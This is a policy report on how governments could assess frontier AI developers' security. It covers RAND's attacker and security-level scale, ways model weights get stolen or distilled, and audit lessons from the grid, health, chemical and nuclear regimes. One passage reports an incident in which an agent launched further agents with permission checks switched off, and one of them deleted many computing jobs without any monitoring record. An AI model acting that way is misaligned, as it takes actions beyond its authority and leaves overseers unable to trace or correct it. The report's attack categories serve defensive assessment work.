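# Government capacity to assess the security of frontier AI models

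## What an assessor of frontier AI security has to establish

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. A security assessment of such a company is an outsider's examination of how well it protects its models, and the computers that train them, against theft, tampering and unauthorised use. Government agencies have long examined nuclear plants, chemical sites and defence contractors in a similar way, but the practice is new for AI developers. When a company tells a regulator that nobody can steal its models, the regulator first has to work out what evidence it would need to believe the claim.

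A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training, stored in very large files. A thief who copies those files can run the model. Training compute means the chips, data centres and control software that a developer uses to train a model. The term also refers to the amount of calculation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Weights and training hardware are largely kept in the same buildings. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, noted that developers keep most weights inside the data centres, although some researchers still had copies on their own laptops.

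Stealing weights saves a rival nearly the whole cost of making them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

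Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model. The original stays in place, so nothing visibly goes missing, and the thief can duplicate the files without limit. The developer also loses every safeguard that depends on running the model on its own servers, such as banning an account or filtering a request, and Thiergart added that the new holder can remove the safety training. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, described the same loss of control over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. He told CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, that safeguards on those models are "effectively meaningless". RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited leaks at Meta in 2023 and at the French developer Mistral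 in early 2024. An assessor does not need to cover models that a developer has deliberately published, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

### Three meanings of "security testing"

People use the phrase "security testing" for three activities, and a government that can do one of them cannot necessarily do the others.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find flaws in software. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 relies on such tests. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) explains that a model's cyber capability, which officials measure with a classified benchmark, triggers the order. The model tests of CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, are also capability evaluations.

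Safeguard testing measures how well a model and the filters around it block harmful requests. Anthropic disclosed a large safeguard failure in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters stayed off for eleven months. The lapse was serious, but a missing filter does not by itself let anyone copy the weights.

A security assessment examines the developer and its defences. A model could refuse every dangerous request and still be stolen from a poorly secured server. Companies' own policies also treat security separately. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds, the security of weights and safeguards on deployed models as separate components. However, how much security a developer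 says a model needs usually depends on the results of capability evaluations.

Some incidents involve unauthorized use of a model but no known theft of its weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key for sending requests to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which the company had not released to the public. They could use the model for about two weeks. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's document, relays Anthropic's finding that nobody accessed the weights. An assessor of weight security would still ask how the key got out, because stolen credentials can also give access to the weights.

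### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

"Secure" means little until someone specifies the attacker. RAND's 2024 framework is the most common way of doing so. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them national security officials and security staff at frontier developers, and compiled 38 attack vectors, that is, distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. They sorted these into nine categories:

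- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main defences, for example through a less protected copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as a flaw in machine learning software
- reaching isolated data or networks, for example by wiretap
- physical entry, up to an armed break-in or a military takeover
- attacks through suppliers
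- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or planting a job candidate

Most of the attack vectors on RAND's list come from real attacks. Without public evidence of a vector, RAND included it if most of the experts who commented thought it was emerging but likely, or if several of them vouched for undisclosed cases.

The experts then rated each vector from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). Each rating represents the rough chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with ordinary defences. According to RAND's press release (RAND, 2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 percent chance. Because the ratings describe one operation, they understate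 the danger from a persistent attacker. If an operation has a 5 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes twenty independent attempts has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Five security levels (SL1 to SL5) correspond to the five classes of attacker (OC1 to OC5), and each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND's rule was to place each measure at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it counters. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably beyond OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so the defences against them appear only at the highest levels.

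| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage with few authorised users, interfaces that resist copying, an insider threat programme |
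| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, confidential computing (hardware that isolates data while in use) |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Advanced network isolation, including measures that were not yet feasible in 2024 |

RAND presented this as a starting point. It expected the benchmarks, the lists of measures under each level, to need correction, and wrote that they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, calls them "preliminary" in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The evidence is also weakest where governments have the most at stake. The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 but much less about OC4 and OC5, and most of them thought it very uncertain how feasible AI-specific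 attacks are.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has since made that level much more concrete. It sets out 262 controls, or individual protective measures, adapted from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls address 31 attack vectors, and RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them in steps over six to twelve months. An assessor who hears that a company "meets SL3" should therefore ask which edition of SL3 the company means. A cross-industry task force that Thiergart co-leads has worked towards SL5.

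### The claims to test

A developer's assurance that its models are secure contains several claims, and evidence for one can leave another untouched.

RAND's levels address the claim that nobody can copy the weights out. To test that claim, an assessor needs to know where every copy is. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. RAND considers bringing all copies onto a few monitored systems a precondition for many other protections. Because a frontier model fills terabytes, a cap on how fast data can leave the protected system, called an egress limit, can slow a theft enough to give monitoring time to catch it. An attacker can also avoid copying the weights by putting a great many questions to the public service and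 training a second model on the answers. RAND counts this technique, called distillation, among its 38 attack vectors, so the assessor has to examine the public interface as well as the storage.

A regulator will also want to know that nobody can alter the weights or a training run without being detected. RAND acknowledged the importance of this but left it out of scope in its 2024 framework, so a good rating for protection against theft is weak evidence of protection against tampering. Some measures serve both purposes (SL3 includes frequent comparison of systems with a known good configuration), but RAND chose them with theft in mind. Thiergart argued that sabotage becomes more tempting as rival states catch up, since a state with equally good models gains less from stealing its rival's models and more from damaging them. She also warned that covert sabotage might at first appear only as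 a gradual loss of performance, which makes it hard to test whether tampering would be detected. Copied weights have to cross a boundary somewhere, but a sabotaged training run may only produce a somewhat worse model than its developers hoped for, which can also happen without sabotage.

The remaining claim is that nobody can use the compute without authority. An intruder who controls the machines can run a model or train another without moving any files off them. AI agents, programs in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, have added to the problem. rud.is recounts an incident from Anthropic's August 2026 report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging that employee's AI use. Old instructions caused the agent to launch further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted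 a large number of computing jobs. Staff learned of the agents only because the jobs had vanished. Anthropic believes that the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this. Without logs, an assessor could also only guess who or what had used the cluster.

None of this covers a developer's know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended RAND's method to the techniques that make models better and found 44 attack vectors. A few lines of code or a short conversation can reveal such a technique, and egress limits can't stop a conversation. A regulator could therefore confirm that the weights are well guarded while the knowledge of how to make similar ones leaks.

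### Expertise, access and authority

To test the claims, an assessor needs expertise, access to evidence and legal authority. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible conclusion in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, which studied seven American compliance regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that such a regime needs a set of requirements, a way to verify compliance, a way to enforce it, and an institution with authority, money and expertise. Security gaps appeared more often where one of these was weak.

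Assessors also have to know how states attack. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. An assessor who works only from published incidents will therefore underrate the strongest attackers, especially at SL4 and SL5.

Assessors also need access to a developer's internal information to use that expertise. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists ten controls on its weights, including egress limits, two-person approval for access to the weights, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. As rud.is points out, the company redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not identify the six. A reader of the public version therefore cannot tell which controls are sound and which have known weaknesses. There are good reasons not to publish those weaknesses, but an assessor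 has to know about them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to get access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

An assessor without legal authority sees only what the developer chooses to show. Companies' published safety frameworks are a poor substitute for that authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve of them and found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly determine whether a company had kept them. Five large developers have since published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that these still sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

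The authority also has to be tied to a standard, and the type of standard affects how much expertise the assessor needs. A prescriptive standard specifies which controls to use and how. For example, it might require everyone who handles the weights to log in with a hardware security key. An outcome-based standard specifies what the firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the means. It might require the weights to withstand a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee. An inspector can check the login rule by looking at keys and login settings, but checking the outcome-based rule is far harder because the inspector has to judge what a syndicate could do to this particular company.

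RAND warned that a firm can follow a very flexible framework faithfully and remain insecure, while a very prescriptive one can draw attention away from the firm's own weak points. RAND's security levels combine the two approaches, defining each level by an outcome and listing measures in its benchmark. Mitch and colleagues also proposed a hybrid for the strictest regime they sketched.

### What is publicly known about developers' security

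Anthropic claims to be secure against attackers below the level of states. In May 2025 it described its new ASL-3 measures as protecting weights against non-state attackers. (ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is the company's own category, which also covers safeguards against misuse; it is not RAND's SL3.) According to rud.is, the August 2026 report says the protections address cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently stops such attackers. That statement deserves some weight as applied to Anthropic, because it goes against the company's interest, but less as applied to competitors, whose systems Anthropic does not inspect. The company also expects the task to become harder, partly because new compute keeps coming online at providers whose security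 varies.

Other statements set targets, which are not evidence that anyone has reached them. Google DeepMind's framework recommends protection roughly in line with SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's capabilities, but AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows developers' commitments, found no details that would make the plans credible. Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy includes SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry.

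Most outside estimates put frontier developers at or slightly below SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. AI Lab Watch judged the measures OpenAI had described to be "SL2 or slightly better", based on a document rather than an inspection of OpenAI's systems. In 2026 Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated frontier companies' security as "broadly equivalent" to SL3.

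The most specific report came on 4 December 2026, when the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, wrote that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She added that stronger protection would mean isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow model development. Anthropic said that it had invested significantly in securing its weights, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*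 (2026).

These estimates agree well enough to make SL3 a reasonable guess for the two companies, but they don't support a claim that either could hold off a determined state. A regulator could do little more with them. RAND's list for that level now has 262 controls, so a company "just below SL3" might lack five of them or eighty. It also matters a good deal whether the missing controls protect the model weights or something less important, such as office printers.

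## Auditing against a list of controls

The most direct way to find out how far a developer falls short of SL3 is to check each control on RAND's list. In a control audit, the auditor asks the company to prove that it meets each requirement on a written list, and reports where the proof is inadequate. Regulators in several American industries have relied on such audits for years. Those who audit the electricity grid have published much of their working material, so an outsider can see what they do and what they need to know.

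### A grid audit from notice to penalty

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets security rules, called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, for companies that produce and transmit electricity in bulk. NERC's rules were once voluntary, and some companies did not fully follow them. As Mitch and colleagues recount, NERC asked Congress for stronger powers, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 allowed it to penalise companies that break the rules. Six regional bodies audit companies on NERC's behalf, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the arrangement.

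The Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO) begins an audit by sending the company a letter. The company has four weeks from the date of the letter to list the equipment, people and other items from which the auditors will draw samples. It must submit the rest of its evidence, with a certification from an authorised officer, by the day before the auditors start reviewing documents.

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) describes the common workbook that regional bodies now use instead of each sending its own list of questions. The company first lists its sites, such as control centres and substations, and marks whether each contains systems with a high, medium or low impact on the grid. It then lists the devices in the high- and medium-impact systems, with each device's function, software and network address, and states whether staff or vendors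 can reach it remotely. Further lists cover laptops and memory sticks that staff plug in temporarily, discarded equipment, purchases from vendors, and each time the company activated its incident response plan.

A company could make its audit easier by leaving things off these lists. NERC therefore also asks about devices that the company considered but excluded, and the company may have to explain why. The auditor needs to understand power systems to judge the explanation. For example, the auditor has to know whether an attacker who took over a particular server could affect a control centre.

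The finished workbook would be very useful to an attacker. NERC describes the network addresses in it as extremely sensitive, and companies normally submit them through a protected "evidence locker", which the company can run if the auditors approve. An AI regulator would have the same problem with a list of every place where a developer keeps its weights. The regulator would need its own well-protected store or have to read the list on the developer's premises.

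The first round of requests, which NERC calls Level 1, also covers the company's written procedures. Auditors check whether somebody approved each procedure and whether it has a change history. If a procedure refers to another document for the actual steps, the company may need to supply that too. Folkerth (2023), a consultant at ReliabilityFirst, another of the six regional bodies, explains in *How to Excel at a CIP Audit* that the company's goal is to give the auditors "reasonable assurance" that it complies. The evidence has to be sufficient and appropriate, a test he takes from the US government's standards for performance audits. Applying it takes general auditing skills, such as judging how much proof is enough and whether somebody could have written a document the week before the audit.

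Documents rarely answer all of an auditor's questions. When Texas RE, the regional body for Texas, audits a company, it also asks clarifying questions and reviews internal controls, meaning the company's own checks that its staff follow the rules (Texas RE, 2024). Interviews with the people who run the systems can also fill gaps left by the documents. An engineer may describe a way of approving firewall changes that differs from the written procedure, and an auditor who does not understand firewalls could easily miss the difference.

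In the second round, Level 2, the auditors pick items and dates from the lists and ask for proof that the company did what its procedures require in those cases. They might choose twenty people who left during the year and ask when each one lost access. NERC has long had written guidance on how to choose, including its *Sampling Handbook* (2015), and auditors need some statistics to apply it. If 5 percent of a company's accounts break a rule, a random sample of 60 will contain at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. But if only one of 1,000 accounts breaks the rule, a sample of the same size will miss it 94 percent of the time. Sampling is a good way to find out whether a company generally follows its procedures, but it is likely to miss a single forgotten account that a thief could use.

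The auditors then compare the evidence with each requirement and record possible violations. The workbook has fields for cases already under enforcement and for exceptions, which cover equipment that cannot technically meet a requirement. An auditor has to understand the equipment well enough to judge whether an exception is justified. Deciding on a penalty also requires judging how serious a violation is, because a missing signature and an open route into a control centre may both break a rule. NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Manual* (2020) has a guide to risk-based enforcement and separate guides to the competencies that monitoring and enforcement staff should have.

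Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in regimes of this kind mostly give companies a chance to correct a fault, and keep fines and other punishments for serious, repeated or wilful violations.

The grid's auditors also face audits. In January 2021 FERC ordered NERC to submit audits of all six regional bodies by the end of June 2023, according to NERC's filing in response.

### How well such audits have worked

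Mitch and colleagues' 2025 comparison is the most useful overview of these regimes, although it has clear limits. They combined case studies with a literature review and 17 interviews, held from January to March 2025, with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The regimes they chose differ in who runs them, what they protect and whether participation is voluntary. They count seven regimes in the text but list eight in their overview table. The extra one is FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for use by federal agencies. They draw lessons from FedRAMP but leave it out of their later comparison table.

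Besides FedRAMP and the grid, the cases include health records, payment cards and defence contractors. The remaining three cover chemical plants, nuclear plants and contractors with classified work, and involve the approval of particular sites or firms. Some federal experts were reluctant to be interviewed because the interviews coincided with a change of administration. Few of the interviewees worked at AI developers at the time. The most important limitation is that there was too little public data on how secure the regulated companies are to determine which approach gives the best security. The researchers could mostly study only whether companies follow the rules and how regulators check.

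The best-documented failure is in health care. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers more than a million providers, insurers and related organisations. A 2009 law requires the US health department, HHS, to audit them periodically, as HHS Office for Civil Rights' *OCR's HIPAA Audit Program* explains. The Office for Civil Rights, the part of the department that enforces HIPAA, audited 207 organisations in 2016 and 2017, about one in 5,000, and then stopped, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024). Its auditors worked only from documents and checked at most 8 of the 180 items in the audit protocol. Only two of the eight came from HIPAA's security rule, and both concerned how an organisation analyses and manages risk. None covered physical or technical protections, such as how hospital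 staff log in.

Even these audits showed that many of the organisations had made negligible efforts to comply. The office identified serious problems at more than 70 of them and opened follow-up reviews of three.

The office blamed a lack of money. Mitch and colleagues report that its investigative staff fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023. That figure comes from the office's reply to the inspector general, in which it reported a fall from 130 investigators to 91, with a low of 60 in fiscal year 2022. Annual complaints roughly quadrupled over the same period, to 46,401. The office was arguing for a larger budget, so its figures call for some caution, but headcounts are hard to exaggerate and the inspector general accepted that the office faced significant challenges.

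The original report also corrects Mitch and colleagues' description of HIPAA enforcement as relying partly on unannounced, random audits. The office told the inspector general that its audits were voluntary and meant to provide technical help. It therefore opposed a recommendation to make sure organisations correct the faults its auditors find, arguing that a duty to correct them might discourage organisations from taking part. It also said that organisations could choose to pay a penalty instead of correcting the faults, and that it had no power to seek a court order against them. The inspector general replied that paying a penalty does not release anyone from the rules.

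That disagreement has outlasted the rest of the dispute. In July 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General closed three of its four recommendations as implemented, including the one to cover physical and technical safeguards. It closed the other, on correcting faults, as unimplemented.

Defence contracting shows the risk of letting companies vouch for their own security. A clause in the Defense Department's purchasing rules, known as DFARS, requires contractors to protect sensitive but unclassified defence information. The department at first let contractors attest to their own compliance. Mitch and colleagues report that contractors sampled in a July 2019 audit by the department's inspector general had not consistently put the required controls in place. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which RAND places at SL1. The department has since moved towards outside checks through the Cybersecurity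 Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under the programme's final rule, published in October 2024, many contractors need an independent third-party assessment to be eligible for contracts.

Outside checks can also fail if the tools are poor. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, uses automated scans to look for weaknesses in the networks of merchants and payment processors. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), cited by Mitch and colleagues, found that some scanners did not reliably detect known flaws. As a result, some companies were certified while they still had serious weaknesses. An AI regulator that used a scanner to search for stray copies of weights could first test it by hiding a few dummy files and checking whether it finds them.

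Slow audits can lead the agencies that rely on them to use unexamined products. FedRAMP had trouble keeping up with demand. Mitch and colleagues, citing a January 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, write that delays in authorising cloud providers led some federal agencies to use services without authorisation.

Some of these problems would not carry over to frontier AI. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could examine each of them closely with a staff far too small to audit a million health care organisations. But weak legal powers would still be a problem. If audits of AI developers were voluntary, the regulator would have the same difficulty as the health department, because pressing a company to correct its faults might cause it to withdraw.

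### Measures without a standard

An auditor can only check what is on the list, and even the grid's list has had gaps. A 2019 GAO review, which Mitch and colleagues cite, found that the CIP standards did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards organisation. The problem is larger for AI, because some of the most important measures are too new to have a standard.

Mitch and colleagues tested how large it is. They took the 126 measures that RAND's 2024 framework lists for SL2 to SL4 and compared each with five existing documents:

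- NIST's main catalogue of security controls
- the international standard ISO/IEC 27002
- the performance goals of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency
- the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems
- PCI DSS

They report that "several" measures have no formal standard but list only the most critical, in eleven entries, so the share of the 126 without a standard cannot be calculated. Some entries involve new technology, such as confidential computing or monitoring every interaction with the weights. The researchers add that existing standards do not cover egress limits either. Other entries involve tests, including regular attempts by the company's own assessors to get the weights out. The rest are organisational, such as vetting investors, prioritising leak prevention over other goals, and having four independent layers of security.

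The lack of a standard causes a different problem in each of these cases. An engineer could write a detailed requirement for monitoring the weights once companies have more experience with it. It is much harder to say what would prove that a company puts leak prevention ahead of its other goals. To count "four independent layers", an auditor would first need a definition of independence, since two layers that rely on the same administrator's password are arguably one.

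The comparison may overstate the gaps somewhat. The five documents do not include the rules for contractors with classified work, which could cover some of the measures that have no standard here. RAND's 262 controls for SL3 also came later and may fill some of the gaps at that level. The listed gaps are mostly in measures that are specific to AI or unusually demanding, which is encouraging for ordinary security. An auditor who knows NIST's catalogue would recognise much of what a developer has to do.

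Where no standard exists, a regulator could copy an approach from the payment card industry. The industry's security standard, PCI DSS, has detailed requirements but lets a company use a different measure if it can show that the measure achieves the same objective. The approach would suit controls that developers are still inventing. It would also shift the difficult judgement to the auditor, who would have to understand the new measure well enough to say whether it works.

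### An example: who can read the weights?

A developer might say that only authorised staff can read the weights of its best model, and hand over a list of 50 names. NERC's workbook already has most of the forms needed to check this. One lists stores of sensitive information, with their location and protection. Another lists people, including contractors and vendors, with their access rights and the dates they changed jobs or left. The table divides the work between an experienced grid auditor and an engineer who has built or run large AI models.

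| Question | What a grid auditor could check | What needs an AI engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the weights? | The developer's list of stores, how it protects them, and changes during the year | Whether the list leaves out copies saved during training, modified versions, or copies at a cloud provider |
| Who has permission? | The 50 names against the access settings in the storage system | Whether other people can reach the weights indirectly, through programs that load them |
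| Do leavers lose access? | Staff records against the dates on which accounts closed, including shared accounts | Little |
| Who has read them? | Access logs for a sample of days against the 50 names | Whether the logs show which person, or AI agent, started each program that read the weights |
| Who can get to the machines? | Doors, badge readers and entry records | Whether someone with physical access could copy weights from a running machine |

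The grid auditor's half of this is valuable. Suppose the auditor finds that two contractors who left in March still had working accounts in May. That is a clear violation that the developer can correct in an afternoon, and it is the sort of lapse a thief with stolen credentials would exploit. Because access settings are computer records, the auditor can use a program to compare every account with the list of names instead of relying on a sample.

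The audit needs the engineer because the developer's list of 50 names may omit people who can read the weights. Researchers who cannot open the weight files may still be allowed to run programs on a cluster whose own account can open them. If 400 researchers can submit programs there, and nothing prevents a program from copying what it loads, then about 450 people can in effect read the weights. An auditor who checked only the file permissions would see that they match the developer's list and find nothing wrong. AI agents make this worse, since an agent may act with the permissions of the employee who started it.

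It is also harder to judge whether a developer's list of important machines is complete than whether a grid operator's is. A substation stays where it is, and its importance depends on what it controls. Model weights are files, so a minor test machine becomes as important as the main store once somebody copies the weights onto it. Training also produces a series of saved copies, and the later ones may be nearly as good as the finished model. Somebody who knows how the developer trains and tests its models can trace where these copies go. A grid auditor would know to ask about excluded machines but would struggle to judge the answer.

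Working alone, the grid auditor could therefore confirm that only approved people had permission to read the files on the stores the developer listed, which is less than the developer claimed. If the audit team included one or two engineers with the right to inspect the cluster's settings, it could check much of the rest of the claim.

### The complaint about box-ticking

Many security specialists dislike this kind of audit. One expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume that completing the list has made them secure. Others they interviewed said prescriptive rules did not allow for the variety of real systems. One security manager, however, found the detailed rules for classified work easier to understand and follow because they left little room for doubt.

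The evidence in favour of these audits comes from organisations that had not implemented even the required controls. Regulators of health care organisations and defence contractors relied largely on the organisations' own assessments of whether they followed the rules. When auditors eventually checked, they found basic protections missing in both sectors. Mitch and colleagues conclude that companies are less likely to comply fully without independent checks.

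The two cases are strong evidence that self-assessment is unreliable, but weaker evidence that audits help. Neither compares audited companies with similar unaudited ones, and the inspector general thought that the health department's audits had probably done little for cybersecurity. Those audits covered only 4 percent of the protocol and required no corrections, so the same may not be true of audits in general. The complaint about box-ticking rests largely on practitioners' opinions. None of the evidence measures how often companies under either system lose data to an attacker.

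Both sides can be right about different attackers. Multifactor authentication gives a company much the same protection against criminals with stolen passwords whether the company adopted it out of conviction or only to satisfy an auditor. Most of the measures at SL2, and many at SL3, are of this kind, so completing the checklist at those levels is real progress. But a state intelligence service can read the same checklist and look for a way in that the list does not cover. At SL4 and above, a regulator with only a control audit would know that the developer had implemented the listed controls, but not whether the weights were safe.

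## Approving and inspecting high-risk sites

Some regulators judge a site's whole defence instead of checking it against a common list of controls. They define what the owner has to prevent, make the owner write a plan for that site, and inspect the site to see whether the plan works. This is closer to what a regulator would need at SL4 and above, where a control audit is not enough. American officials have used this method for chemical plants, nuclear plants and companies that handle classified information.

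### A security plan for every chemical site

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007 to keep terrorists from releasing dangerous chemicals or stealing them to make weapons. CISA, a DHS agency, later ran the programme. About 45,000 American sites made, used or stored hazardous chemicals in 2023, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026. CISA had designated about 3,200 of them, or 7 percent, as high-risk.

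CISA selected these sites mainly by which chemicals they held and how much. The rules listed more than 300 chemicals, and a company had to report any that it held, or planned to hold, above a threshold amount. CISA then decided whether the site was high-risk and, if so, assigned it to one of four tiers. The list also grouped chemicals by whether the danger was release, theft or sabotage. For example, toxic gas could be released near a town, and ingredients for explosives could be stolen and used elsewhere.

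A high-risk site had to examine its own weak points and write a site security plan. The plan explained how the site would meet 18 outcome-based standards on matters such as the perimeter, access to sensitive areas, staff checks and computer systems. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that houses high-risk chemicals for research. A rule requiring a fence would make little sense on an open campus, but the university could protect the chemicals by controlling who enters the building.

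DHS staff worked on the plans with the companies and had to approve them. CISA was supposed to inspect each site every two years to see how fully the owner was following the plan, and it could order corrections. CISA officials told GAO that inspectors had found intrusion alarms that nobody monitored, poor control over mislabelled chemicals, and missing background checks.

A plan of this kind turns a vague aim into promises that an inspector can check. An inspector can easily check whether two employees are present whenever anyone opens the store, but would find it hard to audit whether the site "deters theft". Most of the difficult judgement therefore falls on the official who approves the plan. For an AI developer's plan, that official would have to decide whether the proposed measures would stop the attacker, while later inspectors could mostly check whether the company had kept its promises.

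The approving official also needs current guidance on what counts as adequate security, and DHS handled this badly under CFATS. It issued guidance on the 18 standards in 2009. A 2020 GAO review, cited by Mitch and colleagues, found that the department had not reviewed or updated the cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. Some companies considered it no longer relevant to them. Outcome-based standards should stay current longer than prescriptive ones because they leave the methods to the firm, but old guidance can still lead an official to approve an outdated plan. AI security guidance would become outdated much faster. RAND expanded its list of measures for SL3 into a detailed set of controls within about two years.

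### What remained after the law expired

CFATS rested on a law that Congress had to renew. The House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported. The law expired on 28 July 2023. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Statutes* explains that the agency can no longer inspect sites or require companies to carry out their security plans, including plans it had already approved.

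Representative Laurel Lee of Florida proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill to bring the programme back, according to 3E, a chemical compliance firm. But the programme was still discontinued when GAO reported in September 2026, more than three years after the law expired.

Nobody knows how much less secure the sites have become. CISA told GAO that it had not assessed the effect, and it can no longer find out which sites are high-risk. GAO wanted to analyse the old inspection data but judged them unreliable because of how CISA now stores them. CISA still offers voluntary help through its ChemLock programme, but it has cut most of the on-site assessments after losing staff.

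Companies also told GAO that they had lost contacts at CISA who knew their sites well and with whom they could discuss weaknesses candidly. GAO spoke to only six companies, so their views may not be typical, but CISA officials confirmed that experienced chemical security staff had left. Staff at a regulator that approves individual plans learn about each site over years, and the regulator loses much of that knowledge when they leave. If Congress wrote an AI security law with an expiry date and let it lapse for a few months, the regulator could lose people who understood how each developer stores its weights.

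### Nuclear plants and the design basis threat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, starts by defining the attacker that a site must be able to defend against. This definition, called the design basis threat, covers the attacker's characteristics, equipment and tactics. The public regulations describe it in general terms, including armed assault, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattack, but the NRC keeps the details secret.

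The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes two such threats. Every nuclear power plant must protect itself against sabotage that could release radiation. Two fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, handle enough weapons-usable material that they must also protect it against theft. Stealing this material resembles stealing model weights, while sabotage is closer to tampering with a training run.

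The owner then works out what the assumed attacker would have to destroy. The NRC calls this a target set, meaning the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or expose spent fuel. For example, if two pumps can each cool the reactor, an attacker may have to disable both. The owner can then concentrate its guards and barriers on keeping at least one pump working.

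Plants also need an NRC-approved cyber security plan that explains how the owner protects the digital systems involved in safety, security and emergency response. The NRC checked cyber security every two years until 2026, when the commissioners extended the interval to three. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the memorandum that records their decision, also told staff to work out whether the agency could take over cyber inspection work that contractors now support.

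NRC resident inspectors have offices at the plants and follow daily work, while specialists visit for particular security inspections. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, the normal programme involves thousands of inspection hours for each reactor, and 90 of the 95 reactors under NRC oversight reached the highest category for safety and security in 2025.

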